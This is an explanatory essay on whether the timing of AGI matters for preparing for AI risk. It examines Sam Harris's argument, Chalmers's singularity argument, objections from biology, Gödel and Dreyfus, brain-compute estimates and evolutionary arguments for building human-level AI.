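# Does It Matter When AGI Arrives? Preparing for AI Risk and the Premises for Expecting Superhuman Machines

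## The claim that the date does not matter, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers, investors and governments put a good deal of effort into guessing when it will arrive, but some people think the date does not matter. They argue that if machines will eventually exceed human intelligence, and nobody knows how long it will take to make such machines safe, then preparation should start now. The clearest popular statement of this view is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a TED talk that the American neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave in June 2016.

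Harris tells his audience that anyone who doubts the coming of superintelligent AI has to find a fault in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand at a peak of intelligence, and probably not near one.

He regards the information-processing claim as hardly an assumption, because machines already beat people at narrow tasks and the brain proves that matter can think flexibly across many domains. He expects improvement to continue because people want to cure Alzheimer's disease and understand their economies, so they will build better machines if they can. He thinks only something on the scale of a nuclear war or an asteroid impact would stop them for good. On the last point, he describes a spectrum of intelligence with a chicken low down, ordinary people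 higher up and the mathematician John von Neumann higher still, and argues that it very likely extends well past von Neumann.

Harris says the rate of progress "doesn't matter", because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone."

### Mars and the aliens

Harris is responding to AI researchers who tell the public to relax because superhuman AI is 50 or 100 years away. He quotes one without naming them: "Worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Harris replies that citing the time horizon is "a total non sequitur".

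The researcher is almost certainly Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. The closest match is a remark he made at a San Francisco conference in March 2016, which Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported as "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng was talking about killer robots and about the present, and AI safety is a much broader subject. Someone can find killer robots silly and still want to know how to make a powerful system do what its makers intend.

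Ng had already made the comparison at greater length in a February 2015 interview, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that Mars might have a serious population problem in some hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Some AI might also turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he did not know how to do useful work on that either. This is a better argument than the one Harris refutes, because Ng cites the distant date as a reason to think that nobody can yet tell what helpful work would look like.

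Harris answers that, whenever superintelligence arrives, "we have no idea how long it will take us" to create the conditions for building it safely. If that takes sixty years and superintelligence is fifty years away, the work should have begun ten years ago. He adds that fifty years is not long to solve one of the hardest problems our species will ever face.

Harris illustrates the point with an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Aliens send a message to Earth saying that they will land in 50 years and that we should get ready. Harris doubts that anyone would simply count down the months. Russell has told the story in several forms. In a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, which he signed with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, the aliens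 promise to come in "a few decades" and humanity answers "call us when you get here". In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as Henshall retells it in a profile for *Time*, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and get an out-of-office reply.

In each version of the analogy, the aliens' arrival has a date and nobody doubts it. The analogy would be much less persuasive if the aliens had written that they might arrive sometime in the next ten thousand years.

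### Two claims

Harris's argument conflates the prediction that machines will eventually exceed human intelligence with the inference that this alone is reason enough to act now, whatever the date. The two need different kinds of evidence, and either can be true without the other.

A person can accept that superhuman machines will arrive without concluding that the date does not matter. In 2015, Ng granted that dangerous AI might exist one day, and he did not think creativity would always be beyond computers. If he had been right that the danger was centuries away, the machines would still have come, but a safety programme begun in 2015 might have done nothing for the people who had to live with them, because work done that long before a technology exists is unlikely to help much.

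The inference is that if superhuman machines are coming at some point, we should start preparing now. This can be sound even if they never come, and the advice to start now can also be justified without predicting that they will. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thinks that "even a small chance" of machines improving themselves far beyond us is reason to consider what form that might take and whether anyone can influence it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, reason like defence planners, who prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

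In the current version of the claim that the date does not matter, Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask instead "how should we prepare for a range of possible AI futures?" But they still take the date into account. They note that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, and that if those leaders are right, governments would have to do much of the recommended preparation in far less time, or events might overtake it.

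### AGI, superintelligence, timelines and takeoff

People have never agreed on what counts as AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. Sarma and colleagues borrow a phrase from OpenAI's charter and define AGI as systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define it as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities, each of which counts for 10 percent of the score, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with both getting zero for storing new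 long-term memories. A system could score 100 percent and still lack the specialist knowledge of a tax lawyer, because the scale measures human-level cognition and not economic usefulness.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both forecasts are now outdated, but the 69-year gap is still informative because the same pool of researchers gave both answers in the same survey. Some of the gap may come from the time between a capability existing and an economy using it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

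Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at almost all intellectual work. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described it to experts as machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. People often give it as a single year, but it is properly a probability distribution, such as a 30 percent chance by 2030, a 60 percent chance by 2040 and a 5 percent chance that it never arrives. The difference matters a lot for planning, because two people can give the same median year while one thinks arrival next year is quite possible and the other rules it out.

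Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is a separate question from its date. AGI could come in 2028 and take thirty years to grow into superintelligence, or come in 2090 and take a week. Müller and Bostrom separated the two questions in their survey by asking respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist at some point, and then to estimate how soon superintelligence would follow. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and 75 percent within thirty. The survey predates today's language models, so its estimates are more outdated than the wording of its questions.

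### From Turing to Chalmers

The idea is much older than Harris. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk, Alan Turing (1951) started from what he called the universality of digital computers. With enough storage and speed, one such computer can imitate any other calculating machine whose behavior can in principle be calculated. If the brain is such a machine, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain. Turing admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, and guessed that it would need a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer of his day, unless storage improved.

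Near the end of the talk, Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than people do, "and then where should we be?" He called this prospect "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. He compared it with the chance that pigs or rats might one day supersede us, which he said doesn't worry us because we feel that any such event is millions of years off. So in one of the earliest statements of the worry, the date is part of the reason that machines cause anxiety and rats do not.

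In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

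Good's most famous line is that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make. As Gizmodo pointed out, writers who quote it tend to drop the condition at the end, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on building the machine early. He therefore cared about when it arrived and wanted it soon.

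Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered steps, so that an opponent would have to say which step fails. It uses three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Slightly reworded, the argument runs:

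1. Before long, absent defeaters, AI will exist.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, "soon after" to mean within decades, and "before too long" to mean within the sum of those two intervals. He chose such wide margins deliberately, after listing several bolder predictions, starting with Good's. In 2010, he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said it would surprise him within three decades.

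A defeater is whatever stops capable agents from using their ability to build intelligent systems. Chalmers has in mind disaster, unwillingness and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might wreck the necessary technology, or people might decide that superintelligence is a bad idea and block the research. He keeps the term narrow because, if it covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would show only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

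Harris's assumptions roughly fit this scheme. His claim about information processing belongs under step 1, though Chalmers assumes less there, since he needs only that the brain is some kind of machine whose behaviour people could reproduce, even if it is not a computer. Chalmers also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can leave aside whether the machine understands anything.

Harris's claim that people will keep improving their machines also supports step 1, and it comes close to denying that there will be any defeaters. "There's no brake to pull," he says. Chalmers allows for defeaters, and this is the largest difference between them. It makes Harris's conclusion bolder, because he predicts superintelligence outright, while Chalmers predicts it only if nothing intervenes.

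Steps 2 and 3 both need the claim that humans are not near the peak of intelligence, but the possibility of greater intelligence does not show that there is a way to reach it. Harris partly fills this gap by saying that machines smarter than people "will begin to improve themselves". This is Good's intelligence explosion, which is not one of Harris's three listed assumptions. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, is too quick to treat those three assumptions as enough to establish "the inevitability of superintelligent AI".

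The two men also measure intelligence differently. Harris imagines a machine that is no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but runs a million times faster, so it does about 20,000 years of human-level work in a week. He calls this machine superintelligent. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so by his measure the machine would be exactly as intelligent as the team, though it would still change the world.

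Chalmers's timescale of centuries and the "50 or 100 years" that Harris was arguing against now look very cautious. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligence could come that soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

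## Whether intelligence depends on living tissue

Harris's first assumption is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. An obvious weak point is that, until very recently, everything people called intelligent was alive. Perhaps brains can think because of what they are made of, and silicon will never match them.

The opposing thesis is substrate independence, which holds that intelligence depends on how a system is organised and not on its material.

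### Pain, mousetraps and Turing machines

In the 1960s some philosophers held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, so that pain, for example, is the firing of certain nerve fibres. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in 1967, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts. Humans, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were one kind of brain state, all these animals would have to share some physical-chemical state whenever they were in pain and at no other time. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false. He proposed instead that one kind of mental state can occur in many kinds of physical system, a view called multiple realizability.

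Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a person cry out and want it to stop. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor noted in 1972 that mousetraps are defined in the same way. A spring trap and a sticky board have little in common physically, but both are mousetraps because both catch mice.

David Lewis replied to Putnam that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next. That may rescue the brain-state theory, but Lewis also concedes that different physical states can do the same job, which is what AI requires.

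Octopuses still have neurons, though, so Putnam's animals show only that different kinds of living tissue can feel pain. Alan Turing's work extends the argument to silicon. In 1936 he described an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. It can carry out an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for turning an input into an output. One such machine can imitate any other by taking the other's description as input, which is the basis of the universality he later described on the radio. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited time and memory.

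An algorithm should do the same thing on any computer. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls computation "substrate flexible" because many materials can be used to compute, but some, such as cheese, cannot. He traces the link between computation and brains to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who showed in the 1940s that networks of highly simplified neurons can perform logical operations. Stephen Kleene and others later showed that such networks can run any algorithm if given a tape-like memory.

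Together these ideas give an argument for intelligent machines:

1. A system is intelligent because of what it does, which depends on how its internal states respond to its surroundings and to one another.
2. Different materials can support the same organisation of internal states.
3. A universal computer can run any algorithm.
4. So if a brain's organisation amounts to an algorithm, or if some algorithm approximates it well enough, a computer can be as intelligent as a brain.

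A lot depends on the "if" in step 4, because some processes are not algorithms. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) points to continuous quantities, randomness and chaos, which digital computers can approximate but generally cannot reproduce exactly.

But an approximation may be enough. A computer model of the weather soon drifts from the actual weather, but it goes on producing plausible weather. Similarly, an approximate copy of a brain might soon have different thoughts from the original, but this wouldn't make it less intelligent.

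### The emulation argument

Brain emulation means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers uses it to support the first step of his larger argument, that human-level AI will exist before long:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
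4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be a machine, so he sees no reason to exempt the brain.

Chalmers supports the second line by claiming that people can in principle simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and that they can emulate any machine by simulating its microscopic processes. The third line is close to a definition, because an emulation behaves roughly like a human and Chalmers counts anything that does so as human-level AI.

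The second line is the most open to challenge. Simulating every molecule in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing power, so people would need to leave out most of the detail without losing the intelligence. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers guesses that scientists will be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for any remaining structure that matters, and a third century for the body and its environment. He admits that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

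Brain emulation has made modest progress so far. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain reproduce known circuit dynamics. Mapping now costs much less than it did for the original *C. elegans* work, which cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. But nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal.

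Today's leading AI systems are not emulations, and AI may never be built that way. Chalmers uses emulation to argue that AI is possible, and his second argument is that evolution produced intelligence.

"Information processing" is a vague phrase, as Seth complains. Some of Chalmers's critics also say that intelligence is a matter of understanding, and Chalmers replies that they can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and run the argument again. The argument requires only that some artificial system do what a brain does. That system doesn't have to be a classical digital computer, or any kind of computer, and it could be made of light, analogue circuits or something nobody has thought of.

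### Understanding and consciousness

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes in reply and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this, and that running a program can therefore never be enough for understanding.

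The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese. Searle rejected this, and philosophers still argue about it. But assessing Harris's premise doesn't require settling the dispute, because Searle grants from the start that the answers are good. A machine that could plan a cyberattack would be just as dangerous whether or not it understood what it was doing.

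Chalmers avoids the dispute because he measures intelligence by behaviour. He thinks a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same kind of mind, but he sets that view aside here because machines that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

Much of the recent biological case against AI concerns consciousness as well. Seth defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Living cells constantly rebuild themselves and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. Seth thinks that conscious experience arises from these processes of staying alive, and that a computer, which doesn't rebuild itself, is unlikely to be conscious.

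Anil Seth's best-known argument is that a simulation usually lacks the powers of the thing it simulates. He writes, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A commenter in *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an online discussion, answers that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Both are right about their own examples, so the question is whether intelligence is more like addition, which a simulation can perform, or more like rain, which it can only model.

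Intelligence looks more like addition, which is still addition when simulated. If a simulated engineer designs a bridge, the design is real and people can build from it. Seth largely accepts this. He describes intelligence as "broadly about doing" and grants that an accurate enough simulation of an intelligent process may count as the real thing.

Some of Seth's commentators doubt even his claim about consciousness. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth cites might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to unexpected abilities in very simple systems, and concludes that no one is likely to find convincing limits on what can be conscious. Whether AI systems can be conscious matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but it has little bearing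 on what they can do.

Seth allows that consciousness might be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence. If so, unconscious machines would keep failing at certain tasks, and people could find this out by testing them.

### Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed that people can do something machines cannot. In 1961 he argued that a theorem of mathematical logic shows that the human mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the idea in books published in 1989 and 1994.

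The theorem is Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system S that can prove a moderate amount of arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that in effect says "I am not provable in S". If S proved this sentence, S would contradict itself. Since S is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence, so what the sentence says is true.

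The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains how Lucas applied this to computers. A computer that produces arithmetical truths works like a formal system, so it has a Gödel sentence that it can never produce. A human can see that this sentence is true, so the human is not that computer. Adding the missing sentence to the computer's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a new Gödel sentence.

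A human can see only that the sentence is true if S is consistent, and S can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the human has to know that S is consistent. If S describes the human's own mind, the human has to know that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either, and nobody has shown that they can.

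Lucas replied that when people notice that two of their beliefs contradict each other, they give one up, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both. But his reply doesn't address contradictions that nobody has noticed. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the formal system behind a human mind might be so complicated that no human could work out its Gödel sentence.

Penrose later revised the argument to avoid these problems. Suppose some formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But if I am F, I am also F′, which cannot prove that sentence. This is a contradiction, so no such F exists.

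Chalmers thinks the weakest step in Penrose's argument is the claim that we can know our own reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gives as a counterexample Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which contained a mistake that mathematicians took eleven years to find. Penrose replies that his argument concerns only what mathematicians regard as "unassailably" true, so errors they can correct do not count. McDermott finds this standard too vague to settle anything.

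Lucas and Penrose have not shown that Gödel's theorems make the mind more than a machine. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, concludes that the theorems alone do not imply this, and says that Gödel and other leading logicians held the same view. Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some arithmetical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

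Even if the argument were sound, it would give little reason to think machines are safe. Lucas said he was showing only that the mind is better than a given machine in one respect, which is recognising the truth of certain peculiar sentences. A machine without that ability might still outdo people at engineering, persuasion, war or most mathematics.

Penrose also believes that the brain is a physical system and that its special power comes from quantum processes inside nerve cells. Chalmers points out that if Penrose is right, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. Penrose's argument would then rule out one kind of machine but not others.

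### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus made a different argument against AI in 1972. AI researchers of the time mostly tried to write down knowledge as explicit facts and rules, but Dreyfus argued that human skill doesn't work like that. An experienced driver doesn't consult rules about when to brake, and no list of facts could capture all the common sense people use to follow a simple story. He concluded that no computer could ever match human thinking.

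Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of his day, but Chalmers notes that he allowed that the brain might be a machine of another kind, one that works through processes below the level of symbols and rules, such as those in neural networks. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. They get their abilities from training on huge numbers of examples, so nobody has to write down the rules of common sense for them. The computers that run them still follow rules for adding and multiplying numbers, but Dreyfus was objecting to rules for things like driving a car or following a story.

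### Nonphysical minds

Cartesian dualism holds that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. If this is true and no artificial system can have or imitate such a mind, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers suggests that this may be the most important objection left once he has dealt with the others.

Many forms of dualism are compatible with AI. Chalmers himself is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness is something beyond the physical. A nonphysical mind would rule out AI only if it changed what neurons do in a way that no machine could copy. Chalmers sees little evidence for this and thinks the evidence so far suggests that the brain is mechanical, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. A reader who believes that a soul steers the body has a consistent reason to reject Harris's first assumption, but also has to explain why machines keep acquiring abilities that once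 seemed to require a soul.

### Metabolism and bodies

The second part of the biological view does concern behaviour. Seth argues that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is. He cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their metabolism. He also cites the philosopher Rosa Cao on nitric oxide, a signalling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it at an unworkable number of places.

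Seth uses these findings against a thought experiment in which someone replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, so it seems odd that the mind would disappear. Seth replies that nobody could make such parts, because a perfect substitute for a neuron that fires to clear waste from its own metabolism would need a metabolism too.

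This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever build a perfect silicon neuron, but AI doesn't require one. An emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Programmers can include the timing of the protective firing in the model if the firing affects the rest of the brain, and leave it out otherwise. Cao's point about nitric oxide likewise implies that emulation would be harder, but not obviously that it would be impossible.

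One of Seth's own examples shows why a tangled design need not be the only possible one. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits relied on how close their components were to the power supply, and others worked only at certain room temperatures. Engineers can design ordinary chips that do the same sort of work without depending so closely on their physical material. Evolution may have tied human intelligence to human biology much as Thompson's process tied those circuits to their material.

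To threaten the premise, a biological critic has to show that some useful ability depends on biological details that no artificial system could imitate well enough. Seth raises this possibility and cites the biologist Michael Levin, who argues that living material allows kinds of competence that other materials can't. So far this is a conjecture, and Seth presents it as one.

Other critics say that intelligence needs a body and a culture. Chalmers answers that AI developers can supply both by putting the system in a robot, surrounding it with other intelligent agents, or simulating an environment for it. This would take more resources, and he allows for that in his timescale of centuries.

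Seth also distinguishes between the goals of living things, which come from within, and the goals people give AI systems. He suggests AI may be capable of only a weak form of agency. Even if so, a capable system with a badly chosen goal could harm people in its way, wherever the goal came from.

### How much computing power a brain is worth

The computing power needed to match a brain could be surprisingly small if most biological detail is dispensable, or enormous if all of it matters. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the figure after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

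Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

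He compared this with three other methods:

- **Function:** Take a part of the brain whose work computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical.
- **Energy:** Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing a bit of information. A brain running on about 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, which suggests a ceiling if each operation erases at least one bit.
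- **Communication:** Use the rate at which information moves around the brain as evidence of how much computing it does. He discussed this only briefly.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He warned that these were rough estimates and that neuroscientists had not reached a consensus. Some other estimates are so high that computers would not match the brain's computing power this century.

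When Carlsmith wrote, a leading AI chip, Nvidia's V100, cost about $10,000 and performed around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer cost about $1 billion and performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision commonly used for AI, so a single chip reaches Carlsmith's central figure. By 2024 companies were building clusters of 100,000 such chips, with a combined speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and a million of them would reach 10²¹.

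These comparisons don't mean that an H100 is as intelligent as a person. A computer also needs enough memory, and it has to move data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith mentions one brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its synapses, so the programmer had the computer regenerate them at every step.

Running a system also takes far less computation than creating it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but its developers used a billion times as many to train it. His estimate therefore gives no date for human-level AI. But if it is roughly right, the raw speed of computers is no longer a reason to think AI cannot match a brain.

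### What working AI systems add

Putnam, Turing and Chalmers had to argue from principle because the machines of their day could do little. Present AI systems provide more direct evidence, because they write software, hold conversations and prove theorems on silicon chips, with no metabolism. If a machine performs a task well, that task does not require living tissue, even if the machine does it quite differently from a person. Seth describes what happens inside language models as an "impoverished caricature" of human language processing. If he is right, the case for substrate independence is in one way stronger, because even a crude imitation can do much of what human language processing does.

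This evidence doesn't yet cover everything people can do. In 2025 Seth listed several remaining weaknesses in AI, including adapting quickly to new situations, judging the limits of its own knowledge and learning from small amounts of data. Learning on the job combines all three. A new employee picks up the habits of an office over several months and remembers them, but developers usually stop changing a language model's internal settings before they release it. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories reflects this limitation. Notes and searchable records can help, but they may not fully replace learning a trade.

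Success with text and code is also weak evidence about physical skill. A system can describe how to repair a boiler without being able to do the repair. A plumber uses touch, balance and experience that may never have been written down.

None of these gaps is good evidence that living tissue is necessary, because each has a more ordinary explanation. Developers have far more text to train on than records of touch and movement, and they have practical reasons to keep a model fixed once they have tested it. The biological view would be more plausible if machines still lacked some ability after developers gave them suitable bodies, plenty of experience and a way to keep learning.

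## Whether people can build what evolution produced

Something can be physically possible and still be too hard for people to build. Even if silicon can support intelligence, somebody has to work out how to organise the silicon so that it does.

The usual reason for optimism is that evolution has already produced human intelligence. Natural selection did this without planning ahead, so engineers, who can plan, should need far less time. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to the history of flight, in which birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people mastered it. Chalmers gives the argument two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

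Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, identify two arguments that people can build what evolution produced. One treats evolution as evidence about how hard the problem is. If a blind process could produce intelligence, workable designs can't be very rare, and engineers will find one by their own methods. This assumes that engineers are good at finding such designs, which needs evidence other than evolution.

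The other, more literal argument is that with fast enough computers, people could run something like evolution in software until intelligence appeared. To estimate the speed required, Shulman and Bostrom started with the roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive today and generously gave each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly. Adding a factor of ten for other animals makes 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating them over a billion years of evolution, and finishing within a year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the detail in each neuron. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and even a million H100 chips would fall far short of the low estimate. Shulman and Bostrom's own inputs seem to give a low end nearer 10³⁴, which would put the simulation even further out of reach.

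Engineers could skip much of this work. A lot of natural selection acted on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it often worked against intelligence because big brains use a lot of energy. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether skipping these parts would reduce the work by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so they doubted that copying evolution literally would work. Today's developers mostly train a network by repeatedly adjusting its settings in whatever direction reduces its errors, instead of copying evolution.

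### Only the winners can ask

Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced it, everyone who wondered about the matter would still live on a planet where it happened. So we can't infer from our own existence how likely it was.

This is an observation selection effect, and philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compare two approaches:

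- **The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA):** Reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings.
- **The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA):** In addition, treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

They illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1000. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only 1 percent of people are after tails. Under SIA, you should have started out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your low room number cancels this out, so heads and tails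 are now equally likely.

Under SSA alone, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve, since all evolved intelligent beings will find that it evolved. Under SIA, our existence is overwhelming evidence that it is fairly easy, because there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with people like us if it were easy than if it were hard. Even if all the other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard scenario is false.

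Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing so much confidence from the fact that we exist. They add that under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. SIA may still be correct, but it is a weak basis for a forecast about engineering.

### Crows, octopuses and locks

People who reject SIA need evidence beyond what the selection effect guarantees. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not that clever animals evolved in other lineages.

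The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses now have good memories and use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are impressively intelligent too. These separate lineages developed similar abilities independently, which biologists call convergent evolution. This suggests that the evolution of complex learning and tool use from simple nerves was not extraordinarily unlikely.

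But these lineages could still all depend on the same earlier luck. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have been a fluke. The common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but they all use opsins, proteins already present in the common ancestor. And crow brains may work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence. No other living species has reached the human level, though Shulman and Bostrom point out that the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool-user.

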